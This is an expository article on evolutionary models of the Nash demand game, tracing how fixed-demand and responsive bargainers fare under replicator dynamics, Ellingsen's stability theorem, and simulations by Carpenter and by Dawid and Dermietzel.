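# The evolution of obstinate and adaptive bargainers in demand games

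## The demand game and the kinds of bargainer in it

A demand game reduces bargaining to a single move. Two players each claim a share of a surplus without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the surplus, each player gets what they claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. Economists usually call it the Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash, and use it to model wage talks, house sales, tariff talks and other negotiations in which both sides gain from agreement but want different terms.

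Much of the work on the demand game is about what a rational player should claim. Evolutionary models instead begin with a population whose members bargain in different ways. The ways that earn more spread, and researchers look at which remain. Some of these models pit stubborn bargainers, who make the same demand of everyone, against flexible ones, who recognise who they are facing and take what that person leaves. The flexible bargainers never lose a deal, but they often don't easily outcompete the stubborn ones, and the payoffs from a single encounter largely explain why.

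### Every exact division is an equilibrium

Two players claim shares x and y of a surplus of 1. If x + y is at most 1, each player receives their claim, and anything unclaimed goes to waste. Otherwise, both receive 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of claims from which neither player can gain by changing their own claim alone. Suppose the claims are 0.7 and 0.3. If the first player asks for more, the total exceeds 1 and they lose the 0.7; if they ask for less, they get less. The second player likewise can't get more than 0.3 while the first claims 0.7. The same reasoning applies to any two claims that add up to 1, so 0.5 against 0.5 is an equilibrium, and so is 0.99 against 0.01.

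Claims that add up to less than 1 are never an equilibrium, because either player could also claim what is left over. Claims that add up to more than 1 are an equilibrium only when both players demand everything. Each then leaves the other nothing, so neither can gain by changing their claim. In every other case, at least one player could get something by reducing their claim to what the other leaves. Duman and Trockel (2020) observe in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* that the pair in which both demand everything is the game's only equilibrium that wastes the surplus. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, simplifies the game to a surplus of 10 and three possible claims, 3, 5 and 7. The equilibria are again pairs that add up to the whole surplus, namely 3 against 7, 5 against 5 and 7 against 3.

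So we can predict very little from the rules alone. Two players who understand the game perfectly can still end up with nothing if they aim for different equilibria.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's best-known answer, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), doesn't use the demand game. Nash asked instead what conditions a sensible agreement should meet. There should be no other available agreement that both parties prefer. If the parties would choose a division from some set, they should still choose it when some of the other divisions are removed. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Nash also assumed that a person's utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of one party's utilities shouldn't change the agreement. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, with each gain measured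 from what that party would have without a deal. That division is the Nash bargaining solution.

For two parties who are alike, the product is x(1 − x), where x is the first party's share. It is largest at an equal split, where it equals 0.25, compared with 0.21 when the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. The rule can give unequal shares when the parties differ. If the first party would get 0.2 without a deal and the second would get nothing, the product becomes (x − 0.2)(1 − x), and the first party gets 0.6. If both would get nothing without a deal, but the first party's satisfaction grows only as the square root of their share (a common way to represent dislike of risk), the first party gets a third.

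In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The larger number doesn't mean Bill got the better deal, because their utilities have no common measure. When bargainers can exchange money and both value it in the same straightforward way, Nash's solution gives them equal profits.

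Nash also wanted to reach this answer by modelling the negotiation itself, and *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) sets out both approaches. In the version published in 1953, the negotiation ends in a demand game with infinitely many equilibria. Nash dealt with these by blurring the edge of the surplus, so that claims slightly too large still have some chance of going through. A player who pushes for an extra 0.01 then weighs a larger prize against a larger risk of losing it. Someone claiming 0.3 has less to lose by pushing than someone claiming 0.7, so an unequal division between two similar parties isn't stable. As the blur shrinks to nothing, only the equilibrium that maximises the product survives.

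Duman and Trockel doubt that this gives the symmetric solution any special standing, because Nash's blur already treats the two players symmetrically. They show that a blur that weights the players unequally selects an unequal division in the same way, and that for every exact division that gives both players something, there is a weighting that selects it. If they are right, the case for the equal split has to come from outside the rules of the game.

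### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, drew a more practical lesson from the same indeterminacy. At any point between the worst terms each side would accept, at least one side would retreat if it had to, and both sides know this. The advantage therefore goes to a party that has made it impossible for itself to retreat.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that they will pay no more achieves little, since the seller has no reason to believe it. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost them more than $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so they would walk away. A seller who knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell gives in. Schelling notes that the device is fragile,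 since the seller might, for instance, find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet called off.

Commitment here means binding oneself to a demand so that it no longer depends on what the opponent does. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, then seeing it used for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. In the demand game, if one player is bound to 0.7 and the other knows it, the other does best to claim 0.3. Massey (2014), in *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining*, explains that commitment works only if the other party knows about it and has not made a commitment of their own.

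Schelling illustrates the second proviso with an imaginary culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. When people there bargain face to face, whoever speaks first wins. When they bargain by letter, a pledge binds its writer as soon as it is signed, but the other side doesn't learn of it until the letter arrives, so both may sign before either hears from the other. If the buyer has pledged to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, they lose a sale that would have suited them both. A bargainer who can't receive mail can even have an advantage, because no incoming letter can deter them from signing.

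Schelling then adds a variation that comes very close to the later evolutionary models. In it, only part of the population belongs to the cult for which the words are binding, and everybody knows who belongs. Members have the advantage because they can make final offers, while non-members can only haggle. Schelling doesn't take this further, but if the advantage draws more people into the cult, members will increasingly bargain with other members, and each will send a final offer before receiving the other's.

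In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let players in a laboratory game commit in advance to rejecting certain proposals. The players exploited this advantage, but less than theory predicts.

### Obstinate and responsive types

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) models a population that contains both obstinate and responsive bargainers. An obstinate type makes the same demand of every opponent. Fair obstinate types demand exactly half, greedy ones more than half, and modest ones less. A responsive type, which Ellingsen calls "sophisticated", recognises the opponent's type before making a claim. Against an obstinate opponent who demands d, it claims the remaining 1 − d. When two responsive types meet, neither has a fixed demand for the other to answer, and Ellingsen simply assumes that they split equally.

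With the greedy demand set at 0.7 and the modest one at 0.3, each type in the left-hand column earns the following against each opponent:

| | Modest | Fair | Greedy | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fair (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Greedy (0.7) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Responsive | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

No type does better against an obstinate opponent than the responsive type, which always gets the largest share the opponent's demand permits. Its flexibility gets it a deal with everyone, but also makes it the ideal opponent for a greedy type. As the last column shows, a greedy type earns 0.7 against a responsive opponent, while another responsive type earns only 0.5.

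The fair type is odd in a different way, because it gets nothing against a greedy opponent when it could get 0.3 by giving way. However, its refusal also deprives the greedy opponent of 0.7.

Models differ in how they treat an unclaimed remainder and in how one bargainer recognises another's type. Under the rule used here, two modest types take 0.3 each and waste 0.4. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, divide the whole surplus in proportion to the claims, so two modest types get half each and a modest type facing a fair one gets 0.375. They also point out that Ellingsen relies on a kind of truthful communication for recognising types, without explaining how it would work. They suggest reading the types as shorthand for how firmly parties have committed themselves before the talks begin, as when a union and an employer make public statements of differing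 strength.

### Other things called adaptive

"Adaptive" has more than one meaning in this literature. A responsive bargainer adapts within the encounter, to the current opponent's type. The bargainers in the economist Peyton Young's 1993 model don't know their opponent's type. They look at a sample of past demands and claim whatever would do best against that sample. Suppose the sample holds six demands of 0.7 and four of 0.5. A claim of 0.3 would have succeeded every time and earned 0.3, while a claim of 0.5 would have succeeded four times in ten and earned 0.2 on average. So the bargainer claims 0.3 even against an opponent who wants only half, whereas a responsive bargainer would claim 0.5 against that opponent.

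People can also change type between encounters because they have seen others do better. In most of Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, an agent who is due to reconsider looks at some randomly chosen agents and copies the one who has earned the most. An obstinate bargainer can do this too, demanding 0.7 in every negotiation one month and 0.5 in every negotiation the next. A population can therefore adapt even if nobody in it ever adjusts to an opponent.

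### How types spread, and when a population is stable

The standard description of this kind of change is the replicator dynamics. The proportional growth rate of a type's share of the population equals the type's average payoff minus the population's average payoff. If type i has share xᵢ and average payoff uᵢ, and the population average is ū, the share changes at the rate xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

In a population of 80 per cent responsive types and 20 per cent greedy types who demand 0.7, a greedy type gets 0.7 from responsive types and nothing from other greedy types, which averages 0.56. A responsive type gets 0.5 from its own kind and 0.3 from greedy types, which averages 0.46. The population average is 0.48, so the greedy share grows at a rate of 0.08 and the responsive share shrinks at a rate of 0.02. If there are no other types, the shares stop changing when 40 per cent are greedy. Both types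 then earn 0.42, and 16 per cent of meetings are between two greedy bargainers, who get nothing.

Everybody earned 0.5 when everybody was responsive. Types with higher payoffs have spread at every step, yet the population's average payoff has fallen. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, makes the general point that a newcomer with a better strategy may lower the payoffs of those who meet them. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperators gradually turn into defectors.

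The equation came from biology, where payoffs are numbers of offspring and children inherit a parent's strategy. Weibull describes how imitation can also produce it. If people reconsider their strategies at a rate that falls linearly as their payoffs rise, and then copy someone picked at random, a large population approximately follows the replicator dynamics. Nobody can copy a type that isn't there, so an extinct type stays extinct unless mistakes or experiments bring it back.

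A population is evolutionarily stable if any sufficiently small group of newcomers does strictly worse than the incumbents. In a population of only obstinate types, where all the incumbents demand a fair 0.5, newcomers demanding 0.7 get nothing from anybody. If these newcomers make up 5 per cent of the population, the incumbents still earn 0.5 in 95 per cent of their meetings, or 0.475 on average. Newcomers demanding 0.3 earn 0.3, while the incumbents earn 0.5. Newcomers with any other fixed demand also do worse than the incumbents, so the fair population is evolutionarily stable.

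When all bargainers are obstinate, a wasteful arrangement can be as secure as a fair one. In a population with three modest types (who demand 0.3) for every four greedy ones (who demand 0.7), both types earn an average of 0.3, while a fair newcomer would earn only about 0.21.

When responsive newcomers enter the fair population, those who meet a fair type take the remaining half. Two bargainers of the same type split equally, so everyone earns exactly 0.5, however many newcomers there are. The fair population is no longer evolutionarily stable, because these newcomers do no worse than the incumbents. It is still neutrally stable, which requires only that no small group of newcomers does better.

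The difference matters a good deal here because when two types earn the same, selection doesn't restore the old proportions after chance has altered them. Economists call the resulting movement drift. As responsive types accumulate, a greedy newcomer who would have done badly among fair bargainers meets more and more people who give way. Neither test of stability is well suited to this, since each considers one small invasion at a time, starting from an undisturbed population. Stochastic stability, a later concept, allows for mistakes that are rare but never stop.

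### Where the question came from

The contest between stubborn and flexible bargainers is part of a more general question about whether evolution favours people who optimise. Economists have often defended the assumption of rational behaviour by arguing that people who behave otherwise will lose out in the long run. Several economists examined this argument in the early 1990s. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) let some players inherit the rule of choosing the best reply to the previous period's population. They showed that these optimisers need not drive out players who inherit a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do.

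Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, studied competition between players with fixed behaviour and players who optimise. Their earlier paper, *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players* (1993), examined the ability to treat opponents differently according to some visible characteristic, which responsive bargaining requires. Others had produced examples in which such discrimination led evolution away from Nash equilibrium altogether, but Banerjee and Weibull found those examples fragile. They also found that inefficient equilibria can survive among players who discriminate, and that efficient ones can be unstable.

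Ellingsen took up the same question for bargaining, where fixed behaviour has the advantage that Schelling had identified. Ellingsen (1995), the working paper that preceded the article, treats the question as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. It favours commitment to demanding half the surplus when the size of the surplus is certain.

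## Why evolution favours a fixed demand for half

Ellingsen found that when everyone knows the size of the surplus, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half of it, and every deal is an equal split. This happens even though fair types never earn more than the responsive types around them and sometimes earn less. Their presence makes greedy demands unprofitable. The reasoning is easiest to follow if we start with a population that has no responsive types.

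### Obstinate types on their own

A greedy type who demands d and a modest type who demands 1 − d together claim exactly the whole amount, and a population can contain both indefinitely. The modest type gets 1 − d from everyone. The greedy type gets d from modest opponents and nothing from other greedy ones, so if modest types make up a share p of the population, a greedy type earns pd on average. The two types earn the same when p = (1 − d)/d. Greedy types earn more and multiply when p is above this level, and their share shrinks when p is below it.

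With demands of 0.6 and 0.4, two thirds of the population are modest and everyone earns 0.4 on average. Greedy types earn no more than modest ones because a third of their meetings fail. The population loses a fifth of what it could earn, because one meeting in nine is between two greedy types, who get nothing, and four in nine are between two modest types, who leave 0.2 unclaimed.

Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, analysed a version in which players can demand 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) or 2/3 (greedy). If half the population is modest and half is greedy, everyone earns a third on average. A fair newcomer would earn only a quarter, because half of its opponents are greedy, so the mixture is stable. A population in which everyone is fair is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. Skyrms showed that any population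 with more than 70 per cent fair types becomes entirely fair, because fair types then earn at least 0.35, while modest types earn a third and greedy ones at most 0.2. Fewer starting points lead to the unequal mixture than to the fair population, but Skyrms considers them too many to neglect.

Skyrms also examined what happens when people tend to meet their own type. Suppose they are matched with their own type one time in five and with someone at random otherwise. Fair newcomers to a mixture of modest and greedy types then take over, because they earn 0.35 while everyone else earns a third. Ellingsen kept the meetings random but added bargainers who can tell whom they are facing.

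### Ellingsen's premises

Besides the equal split between responsive types, Ellingsen assumes that people meet at random and that everyone knows the size of the surplus. Players lose no payoff for recognising an opponent's type and adapting to it. Types that earn more attract imitators, and each type's share of the population follows the replicator dynamics.

All players know the size of the surplus, so two demands for half are always compatible. Responsive types recognise their opponents, so they can reach a deal with anyone who leaves them something. The ability to adapt carries no payoff penalty and responsive pairs always agree, so a responsive type in a fair population earns exactly what everyone else earns. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result, in some cases a great deal.

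The premise about imitation is the least exact. Dawid and Dermietzel quote Ellingsen's defence that the approach suits a situation as generic as bargaining and that considerable evidence fits accounts of social evolution. This defence only loosely supports a precise equation, but most of what follows needs only the weaker assumption that types with higher payoffs become more common relative to types with lower payoffs.

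In the 1995 working paper, Ellingsen described the fair strategy as accepting only shares of at least half. Its most important trait in the model is that a fair bargainer turns down a smaller share even when the alternative is no deal.

### What a responsive newcomer does to an unequal mixture

In the population where two thirds demand 0.4 and one third demands 0.6, a responsive newcomer takes 0.6 from each modest opponent and 0.4 from each greedy one. It averages 0.533, while everyone else averages 0.4. In Skyrms's mixture of demands for 1/3 and 2/3, the newcomer would average 1/2 and the others 1/3.

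For any greedy demand d between a half and 1, the responsive newcomer's advantage is (2d − 1)(1 − d)/d, which is positive. The newcomer makes the greedy demand against modest opponents and the modest demand against greedy ones, while each incumbent type can make only one of these demands. A responsive newcomer can therefore invade even a mixture that could keep out every fair newcomer.

Modest types then disappear, because people copy those who earn more. A responsive type earns at least as much as a modest one against any opponent, and strictly more against modest, fair and responsive opponents. Against a fair opponent, for example, a type that demands 0.4 gets 0.4 and a responsive type gets 0.5. Greedy types can no longer exploit modest types, but they can exploit responsive types, who also give way to them.

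Dawid and Dermietzel point out that the responsive type removes most of the game's equilibria. With obstinate types alone, there is an equilibrium for every pair of demands that add up to the whole surplus. Once responsive types are possible, only two kinds of equilibrium remain.

In one equilibrium, everyone demands the entire surplus and earns nothing. Nobody can gain by switching alone, because an opponent who demands everything leaves nothing to take. A small group of newcomers can break this equilibrium only if they refuse to give way. Newcomers who always demand half earn 0.5 whenever they meet each other, while the incumbents still earn nothing. Responsive newcomers also earn 0.5 from each other, but they give up the whole surplus to every incumbent they meet, so the incumbents earn twice as much on average.

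In the other kind of equilibrium, the population consists of fair and responsive types, and every meeting ends in an equal split.

### How many fair bargainers it takes

Suppose a share r of the population is responsive and the rest is fair. Everyone earns 0.5. A newcomer who demands an amount g greater than 0.5 gets it from responsive opponents and gets nothing from fair ones, earning gr on average. The newcomer therefore earns more than the others only if gr is greater than 0.5, that is, if r is greater than 1/(2g).

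A demand of 0.6 earns more than a demand for half only if responsive types make up more than 83 per cent of the population. The threshold falls to 62.5 per cent for a demand of 0.8 and to 50 per cent for a demand of 1. The largest demand is the most dangerous because fair types refuse anything above half and responsive types concede whatever the opponent asks, so a newcomer who demands more than half does best by demanding everything.

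To keep out every greedy type, fair types must make up more than half of the population. If they made up exactly half, a newcomer who demands everything would earn the same as the incumbents, and would earn more if a few extra responsive types arrived at the same time.

This gives Ellingsen's theorem for a surplus of known size. The neutrally stable populations are exactly those in which fair types are the majority and everyone else is responsive. None of them is evolutionarily stable, because fair and responsive types earn the same payoff. But after a small disturbance, any of these populations stays close to where it was, and every deal is still an equal split. Ellingsen could therefore conclude that there is a single equilibrium outcome even though infinitely many populations are equilibria.

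Dawid and Dermietzel slightly overstate their result when they count every mixture of fair and responsive types as a Nash equilibrium. If 80 per cent of a large population is responsive, anyone who switches to demanding the whole surplus earns 0.8 instead of 0.5. Everyone earns 0.5 in all of these mixtures, but those with a responsive majority last only until someone makes a large enough demand.

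### Greedy and responsive types without fair ones

In a population without fair types, greedy and responsive types play what biologists call a Hawk–Dove game. The greedy types are the hawks, who exploit those who yield but do badly against each other. Each type does better than the other when it is rare.

Let x be the population share of greedy types, who demand g. Greedy types earn g(1 − x) on average, and responsive types earn (1 − g)x + 0.5(1 − x). The difference is (2g − 1 − x)/2, so the greedy share rises when x is below 2g − 1 and falls when x is above it. At x = 2g − 1, both types earn 2g(1 − g), and a fraction x² of all meetings fail because both parties are greedy.

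| Greedy demand | Responsive share above which it pays among fair types | Greedy share when mixed only with responsive types | Meetings that fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83% | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the greedy demand is 0.8, then 60 per cent of the population is greedy, 36 per cent of meetings fail, and everyone earns 0.32 on average. The responsive types never lose a deal they could have had, but they earn no more than the greedy ones because they settle for 0.2 in three meetings out of five.

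This mixture is stable as long as nobody tries any other demand. But a newcomer who demands 0.9 gets it from the 40 per cent who are responsive and averages 0.36, which is more than the existing average of 0.32. One who demands everything averages 0.4. The higher demand loses no extra deals, since two greedy types clash whether they ask for 0.8 or 0.9. So the greediest type always has the advantage. As it spreads, the greedy share grows and payoffs fall, and the newcomers' descendants end up worse off than the people they replaced. The table shows this escalation from top to bottom.

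Fair newcomers can't stop the escalation while the population is still a mixture of greedy and responsive types. Like the greedy types, they get deals only with the responsive 40 per cent, but they ask for less, so they average 0.2. A modest newcomer who demands 0.2 also earns 0.2. Where fair bargaining is already common, it can keep greed out, but it can't easily enter a population where greed is established. It can spread later, when escalation has left so few responsive types that fair newcomers meet each other more often than they meet anyone who yields.

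### Why fair types pay for the protection they give

Fair types protect the whole population from greed, but this gives them no advantage over responsive types. A responsive type does better than a fair one against modest opponents and against greedy opponents who demand less than the whole, and equally well against everyone else. In game theory terms, responsive behaviour weakly dominates fair obstinacy.

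In Schelling's account, commitment usually helps a bargainer because the other side gives way. A fair type gains nothing this way, because responsive opponents would have agreed to an equal split anyway and greedy opponents are committed to a fixed demand of their own. Refusing a greedy opponent's demand hurts both parties, but in the long run it means fewer people copy the greedy type. Everyone benefits from this, including the responsive types, who contribute nothing to it.

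Suppose 57 per cent of a population is fair, 38 per cent is responsive and 5 per cent has just started demanding 0.8. The greedy types earn 0.304, fair types earn 0.475 and responsive types earn 0.485. The greedy types would have earned 0.76 if everyone else had been responsive, but the fair types' refusals are causing them to die out. While this happens, responsive types do slightly better than fair types. Responsive types start as 40 per cent of the non-greedy population and, under the replicator dynamics, make up just over 41 per cent by the time the greedy types have gone.

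This side effect tends to be larger when the greed is milder, because a milder demand leaves more for responsive types to collect. Newcomers who demand everything leave responsive types nothing, so their failed attempts don't change the ratio of responsive to fair types. Modest newcomers change the ratio because responsive types take more from them than fair types do.

Fair types survive, even though responsive types can do better and never do worse, because their disadvantage exists only while there are greedy or modest types around. In a population that is mostly fair, those types soon disappear, and so does the pressure on fair types. The fair type survives more easily than the dominated strategies that persist among optimisers in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, because it does as well as any alternative whenever the mix of types is not changing.

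Something similar can happen in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argued that the payoffs make responders more prone to erratic behaviour than proposers, and that learning can therefore settle on outcomes that depend on responders' willingness to refuse. Their players learn under constant noise, whereas Ellingsen's theorem concerns small disturbances that come one at a time. Constant noise can push a fair population past its threshold, as it does repeatedly in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations.

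### Where a population ends up depends on where it starts

Ellingsen's theorem identifies which populations can last, but it does not show that a population will ever reach one of them. The advantage of responsive types over fair types can hinder that process.

In a population that starts with equal numbers of fair types, responsive types and greedy types who demand 0.8, the greedy types do worst at first. They earn 0.27, compared with 0.33 for fair types and 0.4 for responsive types, and the replicator dynamics reduce their share from a third to about a fifth. Meanwhile, responsive types keep gaining on fair types. Eventually enough people yield to greedy demands that the greedy types earn more than average, and their share recovers. The fair types die out, and the population settles at 60 per cent greedy and 40 per cent responsive.

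The outcome changes if more of the population is fair at the start. If 45 per cent are fair and the other two types divide the rest equally, the greedy types die out and leave a population that is about 51 per cent fair and 49 per cent responsive, which is barely inside the stable set. If only 42 per cent are fair at the start, the greedy types still die out, but responsive types end up with almost 58 per cent of the population. That population can resist new types that demand 0.8, but not types that demand 0.9. If fewer than about 41 per cent are fair at the start, the greedy types survive and the fair types disappear.

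*Evolutionary Models of Bargaining* (Carpenter, 2002) compared calculations of this kind with computer simulations of individual bargainers. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, one of Carpenter's set-ups was Ellingsen's model with 1,000 agents and no mutations. The simulated populations usually stayed close to the path predicted by the replicator dynamics, and reached Ellingsen's stable set only if fair types started with a certain minimum share.

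The outcome in Ellingsen's theorem is the only one possible in a population that resists disturbance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every population will reach it, or that a few fair types will always spread. They can spread in a population made up entirely of greedy types, as we saw, but not in one where greedy and responsive types coexist.

### Do responsive types respond to each other?

Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, observes that Ellingsen's responsive agents respond only to obstinate agents and aren't really responsive to each other. Ellingsen assumes that two responsive agents split equally, which is the outcome the model goes on to explain for everyone else.

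The objection is right about how the model works. Suppose first that two responsive types always agree, but not always on half. One might take 0.7 and the other 0.3, with each equally likely to get the larger share. Responsive types still average 0.5 when they meet each other, so none of the thresholds change. The same types survive because selection depends on average payoffs.

Outright failure to agree has more effect. Suppose two responsive types end up with nothing one time in ten, so that they average 0.45 from each other. A small group of responsive newcomers in a fair population now earns slightly less than the incumbents, because its members occasionally meet each other. Any failure rate above zero, however small, therefore makes the entirely fair population evolutionarily stable.

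A mixed population now also shifts back towards fair types. If 40 per cent is responsive and the rest is fair, responsive types earn 0.48 and fair types earn 0.5, so the responsive share falls. Greedy or modest newcomers can still temporarily reverse this. With a greedy demand of 0.8, responsive types outearn fair ones whenever there is more than one greedy type for every four responsive types. But once the greedy types have gone, fair types regain their lost share of the population, which they can't do in Ellingsen's original model.

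Two responsive types can't average more than half from each other, since there is only one surplus to divide. Ellingsen's premise that they do average half is therefore as favourable to them as possible. The equal split doesn't depend on this premise. Near the equal split, disagreement between responsive types lowers their payoffs and makes a fair population harder to invade.

It doesn't bring back the unequal mixtures of obstinate types either. The first few responsive newcomers rarely meet each other, so they still average almost 0.533 in the population where some demand 0.4 and the rest demand 0.6.

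Where greedy types who demand 0.8 are already established, though, disagreement between responsive types makes giving way less rewarding. The greedy share rises from 60 to about 64 per cent, and the average payoff drops from 0.32 to 0.29. Fair newcomers still can't invade, because they ask for less than the greedy types and make deals with the same people.

The model doesn't specify how two responsive types negotiate, so we can't use it to work out how often they would fail. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* gives one such account, although for a different kind of adaptive bargainer. Its players meet the same partner repeatedly and learn from the partner's past demands, choosing each time between a low demand, half and a high demand. Some care only about their own share, while others also dislike inequality. Evolution then favours the kind of player that gains more materially over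 the whole series of meetings.

In this model, the players who dislike inequality take over from any starting share above zero, under a broad class of evolutionary rules. Torsell attributes the result to how fast different pairs learn to agree and which agreements they learn. These players don't recognise types as Ellingsen's do, so their success doesn't directly test the theorem. But it does show that which adaptive bargainers prosper can depend on how long they take to agree, and Ellingsen assumes they agree immediately.

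Khan's own model has no obstinate types, so everyone adapts. People look at a sample of the demands from the previous period and choose their own demand by some rule. Khan requires only that if everyone in the sample demanded the same amount x, the person demands either x or the remainder, 1 − x. If the sample is mixed, the rule may prescribe any demand. Newcomers bring in other rules that meet the same requirement.

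The only neutrally stable state is again the one in which everyone demands half. If everyone demands 0.4, a newcomer whose rule is to claim the remainder gets 0.6. If everyone demands 0.6, they all get nothing, while the same newcomer gets 0.4. When everyone demands half, the remainder is also half, so no newcomer can do better.

Khan also finds that in any stable state, each person makes the same demand whatever sample they draw. They behave as if they were obstinate, although none of them is. This unexpectedly supports Ellingsen's conclusion, but the equal split withstands greed for a different reason. In Khan's model, newcomers to the equal split also demand half, because their rules allow no other response to what they see. Ellingsen lets newcomers demand any share, so the equal split lasts only while enough people refuse greedy demands.

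## How the equal split breaks down when adaptive bargainers spread

In Ellingsen's model, fair and responsive types earn the same while every bargain ends in an equal split. Their shares of the population can therefore drift, and fair types can lose their majority. This drift doesn't affect the deals until a greedy newcomer arrives and finds that most people give way.

Chance can bring a small population to that point faster than a large one. Suppose half the members are responsive, everyone earns the same, and each member copies somebody picked at random. The responsive share will then typically move about 5 percentage points from a half in a population of 100, but only half a point in a population of 10,000. Chance can therefore erode a fair majority of 60 or 65 per cent within a few dozen rounds of copying in the small population, but this would take roughly a hundred times as many rounds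 in the large one.

Chance can move the shares either way. Failed invasions by greedy or modest newcomers mostly push them towards responsive types.

### The same greedy minority in two populations

Suppose a tenth of a population demands 0.8. What happens next depends on how the other nine tenths divide between fair and responsive types:

| | Fair | Greedy (0.8) | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: share | 60% | 10% | 30% |
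| First population: average payoff | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Second population: share | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Second population: average payoff | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Fair types earn 0.45 in both populations, since they get half from everyone who isn't greedy. Responsive types earn 0.47 in both, because they also get 0.2 from each greedy opponent. Greedy types earn 0.8 times the responsive share, so only their payoff depends on the mix of fair and responsive types.

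In the first population, greedy types earn far less than everyone else and die out. Under the replicator dynamics, this leaves about 64 per cent fair types and 36 per cent responsive types, and everyone earns 0.5 again.

In the second, greedy types earn the most, by only 0.01. Responsive types also earn more than the average of 0.465, so at first both groups grow at the expense of fair types. By the time 17 per cent of the population is greedy, the fair share has fallen from 30 to 21 per cent and the responsive share has risen slightly to 62. After that, greedy types displace responsive ones too. When greedy types reach 43 per cent, only about 5 per cent of the population is still fair, and the average payoff has fallen to 0.39. The population ends up at the familiar mixture of 60 per cent greedy and 40 per cent responsive, with an average payoff of 0.32.

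The first population can resist one greedy group but still fall to repeated ones. Responsive types make up a third of its non-greedy members before the first greedy group fails, and 36 per cent afterwards. If another greedy group of the same size arrives after each failure, that share rises to 38, 41, 44, 48 and then 54 per cent. The seventh group also shrinks at first, to less than 4 per cent of the population. But responsive types replace some of the fair types in the meantime, and the greedy group recovers and takes over.

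None of this involves drift. A tenth of the population is a large group of newcomers to arrive at once, and smaller groups would each do less damage. But greedy and modest newcomers never give fair types an advantage over responsive ones, so the fair types' share of the population can recover only by chance.

### From greed to disagreement and back

Once greedy types who demand 0.8 are established, demands can keep rising until almost everyone demands the whole surplus and nearly every bargain fails. The population can also skip the intermediate steps, because a newcomer who demands everything outearns everyone else as soon as responsive types are the majority.

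When fair and responsive types are both rare, a return to the equal split depends on which of them is more common. A fair type gets half the surplus from each fair or responsive opponent. A greedy type, who demands everything, gets the whole surplus from each responsive opponent and nothing from anyone else. Fair types therefore earn more than greedy types exactly when they outnumber responsive types.

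Selection doesn't help fair or responsive types spread when nearly everyone is greedy, since neither gets anything from an opponent who demands everything. When both are very rare, a few mistakes or experiments decide which is more common. If fair types are more common, they spread, the greedy types die out and the equal split returns. If responsive types are more common, they mainly raise the greedy types' payoffs.

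### What Carpenter's simulations could not show

Carpenter simulated three variations on a common bargaining model. In one, agents experimented with demands at random; in another, they tended to meet others like themselves; and in the third, some could adapt to their opponents. The simulations usually reached the equilibrium that the equations predicted, although the exact population shares often differed from the predicted ones.

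The version based on Ellingsen's model matched the replicator dynamics closely. This is unsurprising because, as Dawid and Dermietzel explain, the program calculated each type's share in the next period directly from its average payoff in the current one, rather than having individual agents copy one another. Under this rule, fair and responsive types that earn the same do not change in number, and without mutation, greedy types cannot return after dying out. The simulation could therefore show how a population reaches the equal split, but not how it might later leave it.

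### A hundred bargainers with persistent mistakes

Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, circulated in 2004 and published in 2006, restore individual agents and mistakes to the model. In each of 50,000 periods, 100 agents meet in random pairs. Each agent starts with a strategy drawn at random from twelve: the eleven fixed demands from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, and the responsive strategy. From time to time agents reconsider and copy someone's strategy, but on 1 per cent of these occasions they adopt a random one of the twelve instead.

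Their payoff rule divides the whole surplus in proportion to any compatible claims, which slightly reduces the advantage of being responsive. Against an opponent who demands 0.2, a fair type now gets 0.71 instead of 0.5, while a responsive type still gets 0.8. Payoffs against greedy types don't change.

Without the responsive strategy, almost all agents in the model were soon demanding half, and this continued for the rest of the run with only small disturbances from mutation. This happened under both weak and strong selection, regardless of how often agents reconsidered. The unequal mixtures that worried Skyrms were still possible equilibria, but the simulated populations didn't settle in them. When the responsive strategy was available, the equal split still emerged and often lasted a long time, but it repeatedly broke down.

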